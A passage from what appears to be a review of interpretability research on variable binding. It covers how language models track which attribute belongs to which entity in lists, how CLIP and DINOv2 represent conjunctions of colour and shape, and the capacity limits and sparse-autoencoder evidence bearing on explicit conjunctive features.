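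To find out what information this route carries, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a prompt that asked about the third box into a prompt that asked about the first. The two prompts had different objects and labels. When the activations came from the two middle groups of heads, the model tended to name the third object listed in the prompt that received them. These heads therefore mainly carry the box's place in the list, not its label or contents.

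Fine-tuning the model on arithmetic raised its accuracy on the boxes to 82 per cent, but the mechanism stayed the same. Copying the output of the word-fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into the original made the original as accurate as the fine-tuned one.

### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a more general version of this pattern, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the stories they gave the model, Bob might fill one container with beer while Carla fills another with coffee. The model must then say what one character believes a container holds.

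In a pattern called a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside a payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, and if they match, it fetches the payload. This suits a model that reads a story before it sees the question, because it can store information under an address without knowing which information the question will require.

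The model answers the question in two lookbacks. Each character, container and drink has an ordering identifier that marks it as first or second. At the drink's token, the model gathers the identifiers of the character and the container, which serve as the address, and the drink's own identifier, which is the payload. The question supplies pointers that match the address, so the first lookback returns the drink's identifier. The second lookback uses this identifier as a pointer to fetch the word "beer" or "coffee".

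The researchers tested this with two stories, one where the right answer was "coffee" and one where it was "tea". The "tea" story used different drinks and reversed the order of the characters and containers. They copied the last token's vector from the "tea" story into the "coffee" story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector there meant something like "the first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the "coffee" story, which was beer.

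Some stories also state whether one character can see what the other does. The researchers copied activations from a story in which the character could see into one in which the character could not. Between layers 24 and 31, copying only the activations for that statement, or only those for the question and answer, did not change the model's answer, but copying both did. A lookback explains this well, since changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched.

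All of these stories had two characters, and the researchers used only those that the model had answered correctly. "First" and "second" are easy to tell apart, so the results don't show how well the method works for the eleventh of twenty characters.

### Three ways to find an answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tried lists of up to 20 groups and concluded that place is only one of three things that models use to find an answer. They designed pairs of prompts for which each would lead to a different answer:

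| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The right answers are tea and pie. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the second prompt into the original, at a layer where the model has worked out what to look for but hasn't fetched it yet. The new answer shows what the model was looking for:

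- With the positional mechanism, the model looks for a place in the list. Ann comes second in the second prompt, so the model names the second item in the original list, jam.
- With the lexical mechanism, it looks for the entity named in the question. This is now Ann, who loves ale in the original list.
- With the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer to the answer's own token. The pointer leads to pie, which is also in the original list, so the model answers "pie".

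If the copied vector has no effect, the answer is still tea.

In the reflexive mechanism, the model stores a pointer to the answer before it reaches the question, so it doesn't need to know the answer to look for it. Suppose the prompt contains "Tim loves tea" followed by "Who loves tea?" The model copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to the first "tea". It can't copy "tea" back to "Tim" as an address, because attention only reads earlier tokens. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it to "Tim".

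Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention in Gemma-2-2B. When the answer came before the queried entity in the context, they blocked attention from that entity's word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence. Accuracy fell to 6 per cent. When the answer came after the queried entity, the model could use the lexical mechanism instead, and accuracy stayed at 90 per cent even when the word in the question couldn't attend to any of the listed entities.

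They also had to rule out that the copied vector already contained the word "pie", so they changed Ann's food in the second prompt to cod, which isn't in the original list. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. At the usual layer, the vector seems to contain a pointer that matches nothing in the original list.

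### Twenty groups

The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. Most of the ten tasks had three entities in each group, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the copied vector referred to the first or last group, but it explained only about 20 per cent of answers when the vector referred to a group in the middle. For these middle groups, the lexical mechanism took over if the question asked for the last entity in a group, and the reflexive mechanism took over if it asked for the first. Both contributed if it asked for the entity in between.

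This helps to explain why earlier experiments found so much evidence for the positional mechanism. In a list of two or three groups, almost every group is first or last. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the number of groups from 3 to 20, the mechanism gradually weakened in the middle of the list. Longer lists also have more words, so they padded the shorter ones to the same length. The results hardly changed, so the weakening was mainly due to the number of groups.

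The model still tracks position roughly in the middle of the list. Many of the answers that none of the mechanisms predicted exactly came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism would choose. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had no target, the answers spread out around the right position. Binding errors in long lists should therefore often be between neighbours, such as giving Ann the food of someone mentioned just before or after her.

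*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports a similar spread. When a text said that someone removed an object from a box, objects in other boxes also became less likely answers. With two worked examples in the prompt, the effect of position mostly disappeared, so the mechanism may depend on the prompt's format as well as the list's length.

The experiment deliberately made the three mechanisms disagree, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't measure how often models are right. In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer those two shared.

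### Predicting the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula. Suppose that, after the intervention, the positional mechanism refers to group $i_P$, the lexical one to $i_L$ and the reflexive one to $i_R$. The score of the candidate answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

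The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each other term adds a score to a single group, with a weight that depends on the group's place. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

There are $20^3$, or 8,000, combinations of the three places. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each and averaged the model's probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the combinations and tested it on another 15 per cent. The table gives the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities for Gemma-2-2B on the music task. A similarity of 1 means they are identical.

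| Version of the formula | Asked for the person | Asked for the style | Asked for the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

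The full formula averages 95 per cent agreement, which is the paper's headline result. It closely matches the model's average probabilities, but this does not mean it predicts 95 per cent of individual answers. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B and for a task about sports.

The researchers emphasise that predicting from exact position does worse than giving every group equal probability. This comparison understates how useful position is, because the exact version gives every other group a probability of zero. Position alone does much better when the probabilities follow a bell curve. It still fails to account for much of the model's behaviour when the question asks for the person or the instrument, so the other mechanisms are necessary.

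Adding the three terms is a good approximation of how the signals combine, but it leaves out some interactions. For example, the lexical signal was stronger when the group it referred to was near the positional signal's group, and weaker when it was near the reflexive signal's group.

To make the text more natural, the researchers put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups in the boxes task. Gemma-2-2B's behaviour changed little as the text grew to about ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group. This may be one reason language models often miss information in the middle of long documents, though filler without any entities is much simpler than a real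 document.

### Position in newer models and in images

The balance between the mechanisms also depends on a model's architecture. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the experiment on 22 models. Thirteen were standard models, which use rotary position embeddings at every layer. The other nine were hybrids, which encode position differently from layer to layer and in some cases omit it from certain layers. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all thirteen standard models, but in every hybrid the lexical or reflexive mechanism was more common than position. Of the answers that any of the three mechanisms explained, position accounted for 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B and 22 per cent in the smallest Gemma-4 model.

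These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in how they handled attention and position. Limiting attention to nearby text in half of the layers didn't reduce the use of position. When, in addition, the other layers had no position embeddings, the ratio of positional answers to the other two kinds fell by about half.

Leaving out position embeddings in those layers helped with some tasks and hurt others. When a task asked for all the values stored under a key, the model without them scored 81 per cent, against 35 for the standard model. When the task was to choose one of four keys that shared two of their four words, the model without them scored 57 per cent, against 85 for the standard model. Looking for an entity by name works less well if several entities have similar names.

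Training on images may have a similar effect. *Seeing to Generalize (2026)* compared models on text prompts with up to eight objects. Text-only models bound objects by position, while models also trained on images mainly matched the content of the words.

When the objects are in a picture, however, models often use position. *Visual symbolic mechanisms (2025)* found that vision-language models use an object's features to retrieve its position, then use the position to find its other features. The models made more binding errors when objects shared features. This is plausible for such a method, since "the red one" doesn't identify a position if two objects are red. Treisman, by contrast, found that people were no more likely to exchange properties between similar objects than between dissimilar ones.

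An object's position in an image can mean its location or its place in an order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models (2026)* separated the two by swapping activations between mirrored images. The image encoder's output contained both location and order. The positional information that the language model itself added contained only relative order, much like the ordering identifiers in text.

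*The Geometry of Contextual Relations (2026)* also found that models use the order of mention for facts in text, and that later facts are crowded together in the subspace that represents this order. This agrees only partly with the U-shaped result, in which the last groups are easy to tell apart again.

### Two entities in one vector

The lexical mechanism matters for composite latents because, to find "ale" by looking for Ann, the model must have stored something about Ann at the token "ale". If the model used only binding identifiers, it would need to store only the drink and a tag there.

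Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with two prompts. In the first, a pen was in box A and a ball in box Q. The second swapped the objects but kept the boxes in the same order. The researchers copied the activations for "A" and "Q" from the second prompt into the first and asked where the ball was. The copied activations differed from the originals only in which object each box had held, so a model that uses this information should answer A instead of Q. Copying activations this way redirected answers about as often as changing the lexical signal at the last token did, so the box's token contains information about its object that the model uses.

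The two could simply be added. In the notation of the previous section, the activation at "ale" might be

$$h(\text{ale}, \text{Ann}) = f_A(\text{ale}) + b_A(0) + M f_E(\text{Ann}) + u(\text{Ann}, \text{ale})$$

Here $M$ is a fixed matrix that turns a name into an address, like the role matrices described earlier. If the last term is zero, the address is an echo feature, and the same direction represents "this belongs to Ann" whether she loves ale or pie. Otherwise, the address also contains something specific to the pair.

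The task gives some reason to expect addition. When the question mentions Ann, the model has to form a query that will match her food before it has retrieved that food. This is easy if all of Ann's possible foods have the same address. It would be much harder if each pair had an unrelated direction, because the model would have to learn to match the same query to every direction involving Ann, including those for pairs that never appeared in training.

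In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this. They studied attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that find the right box in a list of nine. To isolate the role of order, they multiplied the entries of the query by those of each box's key. They averaged these products for boxes whose place matched the question, then subtracted the average for the other boxes. Two or three directions were usually enough to capture the difference. A similar comparison for the object's identity gave nine or ten directions.

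They then exchanged the order and identity parts of the keys between the right box and another one. Exchanging either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and exchanging both moved most of it. So the model can use the parts separately, as it could if they were added together. But averaging over many prompts would hide anything specific to a single pair, and the two parts left some of the attention scores unexplained.

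Enouen and Galhotra trained linear probes on their small models to predict the object from the activation at the box's label. The probes were right about 99 per cent of the time. However, like the colour classifier in Olah's example, they could also succeed if each label-object pair had its own direction. To show that an object has the same direction at every label, researchers would have to leave some pairs out of the probe's training data and test it on those.

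A vector can also contain information that the model can't use. According to *Slot Machines (2026)*, models represent several entities at a single token, but this information isn't always available for later computations.

Even a question that mentions two entities, such as "What music did Mary play on the guitar?", doesn't require a direction for "Mary with guitar", because attention can select the token that matches both when their addresses are simply added. Suppose each match adds 5 to a token's attention score. A token that matches both Mary and the guitar scores 10, and one that matches only one of them scores 5. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so if the text also has one token that matches only Mary, one that matches only the guitar and one that matches neither, the token that matches both gets about 99 per cent of the attention.

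A more direct test would be to measure the interaction term at the food's token in a long list. If the term isn't zero, researchers could remove it and see whether the model can still find the food from the name.

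## Whether some conjunctions must be represented explicitly

None of the experiments so far required a direction for a combination such as "Ann with ale". The models could keep entities and attributes at separate tokens and match them by tags or addresses. A model may still need conjunctive features when it has to fit a whole scene into one vector, or when what it has learned about a combination doesn't follow from the parts. But there are far more combinations than any model could store.

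### Several objects in one vector

A plain sum of properties is the same for a red circle and a blue square as for a blue circle and a red square. If a later step can tell these cases apart from a vector, the vector must contain something more than that sum. It could have one feature for "red circle" and another for "blue square", but it could also use separate role matrices or magnitudes for the two objects, without a direction for either pair.

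Whether this objection succeeds depends on how the later step reads the vector. Let $A$ and $B$ be the matrices for two roles, and suppose that either object can take either role. The scene with a red circle and a blue square then has two possible vectors, $A(r+c)+B(b+s)$ and $A(b+s)+B(r+c)$, which add up to

$$(A+B)(r+c+b+s)$$

A scene with a red circle and a blue square has two possible vectors, depending on which object has which role. These two vectors add up to the same total as the two for a red square and a blue circle. A linear probe for red circles would have to score both vectors in the first pair above its threshold and both in the second pair below it, which is impossible because the two pairs of scores must have equal totals. Magnitude codes have the same problem. A linear probe can therefore detect red circles in any role only if the vector includes an interaction term. A probe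 that can multiply doesn't need this term, because it can check each role for both red and circle and add the results.

Many vision models pool an image into one vector, so we can use them to test whether some conjunctions must be represented explicitly. CLIP has separate encoders for images and captions, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It scales both vectors to length one and compares them by their dot product, so a caption's vector works like a linear probe on the image's vector.

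Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, gave CLIP pictures of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, with five labels to choose from. On their main test set, it was right 92 per cent of the time when a picture had one object, and 31 per cent when it had two. A better comparison than random guessing, which would be right 20 per cent of the time, is a model that recognises every colour and shape but none of the pairs. For a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", so this model would have three equally good labels and be right 33 per cent of the time. CLIP's errors also fit such a model, since it almost never got both the colour and the shape wrong.

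Fine-tuning on 14 colour-shape combinations raised accuracy on those to 87 per cent but left accuracy on eight new ones at 0.25 per cent. The model had apparently learned to prefer particular labels rather than to pair colours with shapes.

These tests involve both encoders, so they can't show whether the pairing is absent from the image vector or CLIP fails to match it with the caption. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, studied the encoders separately. They first confirmed the failure on three datasets, where CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 50 to 56 per cent of the time. They then trained linear probes to read the colour of a particular object, such as the cube, from the image vector alone. On scenes with two objects and eight colours, the probes were right 96 per cent of the time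 for combinations held out of their training. Probes on caption vectors were right 100 per cent of the time.

The researchers compare these figures with a chance level of 12 per cent. However, a probe that could detect both colours in the scene, but not which one belonged to the cube, would be right half the time. They also trained encoders only to recognise the properties, not to pair them, and probes on these reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for captions. A network can thus retain a good deal of pairing information that its training doesn't require, though CLIP retained more.

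These linear probes were still right 95 per cent of the time on a dataset where the researchers had randomised which attribute appeared on which side, so roles alone can't explain their success. By the argument above, CLIP's image vector must have interaction terms. The image and text encoders seem to store these terms differently, because applying a single matrix to the caption vectors, with both encoders fixed, raised accuracy on swapped captions from 58 to 95 per cent.

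### What CLIP adds to the properties

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) then looked for these terms. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging CLIP's vectors for all the two-object scenes that contained it, and did the same for each property. On one set of images, sums of two object vectors accounted for 84 per cent of the variation between scenes, and sums of property vectors for 71 per cent. They could also edit a scene's vector by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's.

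Subtracting the property vectors from each scene's vector and training new probes on the remainder tests what the object vectors contain beyond the properties. Accuracy for separate properties fell from 94 to 5 per cent, but accuracy for complete objects fell only from 96 to 85 per cent. Subtracting the object vectors instead reduced accuracy for objects to 1 per cent. The remainder after subtracting the property vectors is a kind of interaction term that identifies the object almost by itself. This is good evidence that a pooled vector can represent conjunctions explicitly.

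Two other results make it less clear how much of this CLIP learned and how much is specific to the combination. In an untrained image encoder, accuracy for objects fell from 71 per cent to 66 per cent when the property vectors were removed. The 84 per cent figure required a different vector for each object in each position. With one vector per object, accuracy was 75 per cent, so roles probably carry some of the information as well.

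A different test can easily miss the interaction term. For example, *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) reports that CLIP's scores for red and for sphere predict the presence of a red sphere with a precision score of up to 0.971. But thresholding the sum of the two scores can achieve this even in a purely additive code, so the result doesn't show whether CLIP also has a component specific to red spheres.

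If CLIP built its interaction terms by a general rule, we should be able to predict them for new objects. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of the properties in it, then tested them on objects they had left out. The predicted vectors usually contained the right properties, but for image encoders they contained the right objects at most 20 per cent of the time, even after training on most of the possible objects. CLIP therefore seems to have a separate correction for each object instead of a general rule. Uselis and colleagues suggest that this is why the image and caption encoders don't represent pairs in the same way.

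They also trained models of the same general design from scratch on artificial scenes, and these did learn a rule. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the share of objects in the training data increased from 30 to 40 per cent. Formulas that only added property vectors failed to predict these models' scene vectors, but formulas with products succeeded. The best formula multiplied the properties of both objects, so its product represented the whole scene rather than a single object such as a red circle. Since these models also compare vectors by dot product, they needed some interaction term to do the task.

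### Pairs that only a nonlinear probe can read

The results differ for crowded scenes. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) define binding information as the information a representation contains about which objects are present. They measure it in bits and divide it by the total uncertainty about the objects (39.9 bits for their test images), so a vector that left no doubt about the objects would score 100 per cent. Each image had 18 objects from a set of 64 (eight colours and eight shapes). They tested DINOv2, a model that learns from images without captions. Like many image transformers, it produces a vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector for the whole.

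| Where the probe reads | Kind of probe | Information about objects | Beyond what the properties reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 14% | 1% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 45% | 38% |
| Summary vector | Four-layer network | 49% | 42% |
| All patches | Attention, then quadratic | 92% | 94% |

A quadratic probe multiplies the vector's entries by one another before adding them up. The figures in the right-hand column exclude the information that comes from knowing which colours and shapes are in the image. The 1 per cent slightly understates what linear probes can recover, because the researchers subtracted everything that a quadratic probe could recover about the properties. If they had used linear probes for both measurements, the figure would be about 9 per cent, still far below 38.

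A version of the quadratic probe that shared its weights between objects of the same colour or shape did nearly as well. It projected the vector once for the colour and once for the shape, then took the dot product of the two projections. Huang and colleagues call this a conjunctive encoding of objects. But the probe does the multiplication, so it could also succeed on a role code with no direction for any pair. A vector of about a thousand entries has ample room for a direction for each of the 64 objects, and a linear probe should have found these directions if they existed. In crowded scenes, DINOv2's summary vector therefore seems to keep many pairs without an explicit, linearly readable conjunction for each.

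The number of objects probably explains much of the difference from CLIP, since linear probes also worked on DINOv2 when Uselis and colleagues used two-object scenes. The patch results show that the model represents most of the pairs before it pools the patches. Neither result shows that the model uses this information, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

In an earlier attempt to measure binding, *The Binding Problem in Vision Models* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues proposed a score based on the principal angles between the subspaces for different concepts, which describe how closely the subspaces line up. They planned to check the score with probes and with pairs of images that have the same properties in different combinations. These checks are essential because the subspaces for red and for circle could be at the same angle whether or not a model binds the two properties.

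### When the answer doesn't follow from the parts

Conjunctions might also be necessary when there is only one entity. People know things about Michael Jordan that don't follow from what they know about people called Michael and people called Jordan. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to respond to the two names together in a way that differs from the sum of its responses to each, so some nonlinear part of the model must combine them. If the model then stores the combination as a direction, it has a conjunctive feature for Michael Jordan.

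Arithmetic provides a precise example of the need for a nonlinear step. Suppose a model adds two one-digit numbers and must choose between 4 and 9 as the last digit of the answer. The correct choice is 4 for 2 + 2 and 7 + 7, and 9 for 2 + 7 and 7 + 2. Let $D(a,b)$ be the model's score for 4 minus its score for 9. If each number contributes to the scores separately, then

$$D(2,2) + D(7,7) = D(2,7) + D(7,2)$$

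The left side must be positive and the right side negative, so no choice of contributions can work. A linear probe can't compute XOR on an additive code for the same reason.

An additive rule might work for many names, because a surname that belongs to only one famous athlete is enough to recall the sport. The rule fails when athletes share names. With 100 first names and 100 surnames there are 10,000 possible people, but an additive rule for choosing between two sports has only 199 independent numbers to adjust, so it can store the facts only if they happen to follow an additive pattern.

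*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023) investigated where a model looks up the sport of an athlete whose name consists of two tokens. It traced the lookup to five multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, numbered 2 to 6, but didn't manage to explain it neuron by neuron. An MLP layer processes each token separately, passing weighted sums of its vector through nonlinear neurons. It can therefore combine "Michael" with "Jordan" only after attention has copied information about the first name to the second.

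Locating a nonlinear step doesn't show that the model stores its result as a feature for the person. Suppose a neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{\text{Michael}} + x_{\text{Jordan}} - 1)$$

where each $x$ is 1 if that name is present and 0 otherwise. The neuron is active only for the full name. If its output weights point in the direction for basketball, the residual stream afterwards contains the two names and basketball, and nothing that means "Michael Jordan". The conjunction exists only inside the MLP layer, as the activity of a neuron. A dictionary for the residual stream could describe the result with latents for Michael, Jordan and basketball.

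This possibility also complicates the use of the interaction term. Suppose we compare "Michael Jordan" with "Michael Smith", "Tim Jordan" and "Tim Smith", and only Michael Jordan is a basketball player. The interaction term is then the direction for basketball. It is nonzero and isn't a direction for either name, but the model also uses it for every other basketball player. To establish that the model has a feature for Michael Jordan himself, researchers would need to find a part of the interaction term that other players don't share.

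A separate direction for Jordan could still save computation. A model may store his team, birthplace and shirt number as well as his sport, and neurons in several layers may supply these facts. Each of these layers could detect the full name again from its tokens, or an early layer could write a direction for Jordan once for later layers to read. Either design would let the model recall his sport, so that ability alone doesn't show which one the model uses.

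Additive factual recall does not necessarily contradict this argument. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several independent mechanisms respond to prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", and that their contributions add up in favour of the right answer. Each mechanism may itself be nonlinear, so their outputs can add up even if one of them depends on the combination of tokens in a name.

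### Lookup features for pairs of digits

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes what appear to be explicit conjunctions in how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes sums such as 36 + 59. One route through the model estimates the size of the answer, while another finds its last digit. The second route includes lookup features that are active for particular pairs of final digits. One of them is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. This feature was also active in texts that didn't explicitly ask for a sum, such as one where the model had to work out a journal article's year from its volume number.

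Addition is a stronger case for explicit conjunctions than most composite latents, because the last digit of a sum can't come from separate contributions by the two digits being added. It also requires few conjunctions, since there are only 55 unordered pairs of digits and the model can reuse them in every long addition.

The lookup features are still latents in the terminology used here. The researchers obtained them from a dictionary trained to imitate the model's MLP layers, and a dictionary could split up a more general computation into pairs. For example, a model could represent the ten digits as equally spaced points on a circle, so that adding two digits means adding their angles. The rule

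$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and the similar one for the sine need four products in total. These products depend on both digits, as the argument requires, but none of them stands for "6 and 9". The impossibility of an additive solution thus proves that the model needs interactions between the digits, and leaves open whether it has a unit for each pair.

### How many combinations a model can hold

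A model with 10,000 features has almost 50 million pairs of them. If each pair needed its own neuron, even a very wide layer could compute only a small fraction of them. The model would also need a direction for each pair it passed on, and directions that are active together interfere. By this argument, a model would explicitly represent only the conjunctions that are frequent or useful.

The estimate of one neuron per pair is too pessimistic. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proved that one layer can compute the AND of every pair of $m$ features with far fewer neurons than pairs, if $m$ is large and only a few features are present at once. Each neuron in the construction reads a random selection of features and activates when at least two of them are present. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both red and circle shows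 whether both are present. Other features may also activate some of these neurons, but each neuron reads a different selection, so the average contains little of this interference.

The number of neurons needed depends on how the features enter the layer. If each feature has its own input, the number grows only as a power of $\log m$. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the theorem in the body of the paper gives about $\sqrt{m}$ and the abstract gives about $m^{2/3}$, both up to logarithmic factors. Using one neuron per pair would require about $m^2/2$.

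These bounds describe what happens as $m$ grows very large, so they give little guidance for a particular model. The proof for separate inputs uses a number of neurons proportional to $(\log m)^8$ divided by the square of the permitted error. For 1,000 features, $(\log m)^8$ is already about 5 million with natural logarithms, about ten times the number of pairs. Networks may work with far fewer neurons than the proof uses, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

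A model may not have room to keep all the ANDs, even if computing them takes little work. Hänni and colleagues estimate that the number of features a model can store and compute with is roughly the square of its number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 17 million features, fewer than the 50 million pairs.

The number of pairs active at once also matters. Twenty active features form 190 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Suppose each pair has a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions and a strength of 1. The typical interference with any one reading is the square root of the ratio of active pairs to dimensions. That is about 0.2 for 190 pairs, which is tolerable, but about 1.1 for 4,950 pairs, which is larger than the signal. Making all the pairs weaker would reduce their interference with other features, but wouldn't make it easier to tell the pairs apart.

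Real features aren't random, and interference between related ones can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary. When the networks had few dimensions, or training penalised large weights, they gave overlapping directions to words that often occur together. The presence of "December" then helped to reconstruct "Christmas", so some of the interference added to the signal.

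Frequent combinations may therefore take up less space than the calculation suggests, but frequency alone doesn't make a conjunction worth storing. If nearly every circle is red, knowing that something is a red circle adds little to knowing that it is a circle. A conjunctive feature is useful when the model has to do something for red circles that it couldn't do by responding to red and circle separately.

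### Conjunctions that appear by accident

If space for conjunctions is scarce, it is surprising that probes can find so many. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), Marks observed that linear probes can read the XOR of seemingly unrelated concepts from a language model. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, their AND is $ab$ and their XOR is $a + b - 2ab$. So if linear probes can accurately read both concepts and their AND from a vector, a linear probe can also read their XOR.

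Hänni and colleagues offer an explanation that applies even if the model has no use for these combinations. They prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable, as long as few features are present at once. For example, suppose a neuron receives $a$ with a weight of 1 and $b$ with a weight of −0.5, and replaces negative totals with zero. It outputs 1 for $a$ alone, 0 for $b$ alone and 0.5 for both, which is 0.5 less than the sum of its separate outputs. Across many neurons with different weights, these differences form a direction that a probe can use to detect the AND.

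Such accidental combinations may also explain why the untrained image encoder's vectors still identified objects after the researchers had subtracted the properties. Alternatively, the model may compute some XORs because they are useful, for instance to check whether two statements agree. Useful combinations should be stronger than arbitrary ones, and removing them should change the model's answers. Hänni and colleagues caution that a model may not use a direction even if it explains 80 per cent of the variance, and that it may not use many sparse autoencoder latents either.

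The limit on capacity therefore applies mainly to conjunctions that the model can read reliably. Faint traces of many other pairs may be present without using much capacity. A linear probe can find such a trace by training thousands of weights on a large dataset, but a later layer has to separate it from everything else in the residual stream.

### Which conjunctions are necessary, and where

A model needs an explicit conjunction when it has to respond to a combination in a way that no sum of separate responses can match, and when it can't leave the combining to a later nonlinear step. Where this happens depends on the task:

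| Task | Where the combination must exist | How long the model needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding Ann's drink in a list | Only in attention scores, as a match with her address | Until a head has copied the answer |
| Finding the last digit of a sum | In neurons that respond to both digits | Until they have written the last digit |
| Recalling Michael Jordan's sport | In MLP neurons at "Jordan", after attention has brought "Michael" there | Until they have written the sport, or longer if later layers use his identity |
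| Matching an image of several objects to captions by dot product | In the pooled vector | Until the comparison with the caption |

Only the last task strictly requires the vector that the model passes on to contain the conjunction. For the digits and the name, neuron activity within one layer could be enough. None of these tasks requires a separate direction for each combination, since products of properties can often be used instead.

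A dictionary can also find directions that the model no longer uses. If an early layer writes a direction for Michael Jordan and later layers use it to recall his team and birthplace, the direction may stay in the residual stream long after its last use. An autoencoder trained on a late layer would then have to represent it.

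## What sparse autoencoders recover from bound representations

To judge whether an autoencoder has recovered a bound representation, we need to know how the model stores it. Researchers know this for a few small transformers that they trained on binding tasks and then reverse-engineered. They also know a good deal about how GPT-2 Small tracks two names in one kind of sentence. For most other composite latents, researchers still disagree about how the model encodes the information.

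### An address made by addition

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) reports the most direct experiment. *Investigating Relational Composition*, by one member of a team that included Susie Park and Kushal Jain, gives more detail on what appears to be the same project. The team trained a small transformer to look up facts. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma, like "Alice lives-in Paris,". The prompt ends with a relation and a first entity, and the model has to supply the second entity. Putting the relation first keeps the model from answering by continuing a sequence it has already seen. The model has two layers, each with two attention heads, and no MLP layers. After training on 16 million examples, it answered every test prompt correctly.

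The first layer gathers each fact at its comma. One head copies the first entity and the relation, which together serve as the address, and the other copies the second entity, the payload. Linear probes on the address head's output identified the entity, the relation and the pair with 100 per cent accuracy. In every test prompt, the second layer's query at the end of the prompt matched the right comma's key better than any other comma's.

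Unlike the identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt described, this address contains the entity itself, which makes it closer to the lexical mechanism that models use in long lists. As with red circles, a successful probe for pairs doesn't show that each pair has its own direction. The team therefore averaged the address head's output for each of the 1,000 pairs of entity $E_1$ and relation $R$, and fitted the formula

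$$\text{address}(E_1, R) \approx \mu + u_{E_1} + v_R$$

Here $\mu$ is a vector that all the addresses share, $u_{E_1}$ depends only on the entity and $v_R$ only on the relation. The formula explained 99.8 per cent of the variation between the pairs' averages, which leaves 0.2 per cent for interaction terms. The model chooses from 100 possible payloads. If the first entities come from the same set of 100, there are ten relations, and fitting the formula to 1,000 unrelated vectors would explain only about 11 per cent of their variation.

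This head could not have learned a lookup table with an arbitrary vector for every pair, which is the alternative the write-up contrasts with this result. In the first layer, a token's value vector doesn't depend on the other tokens, so the head's output is additive unless the attention weights vary from pair to pair. Even then, the head can only mix the same vectors in different proportions. Models with MLP layers don't have this restriction, so the experiment is only weak evidence that they also build addresses by addition.

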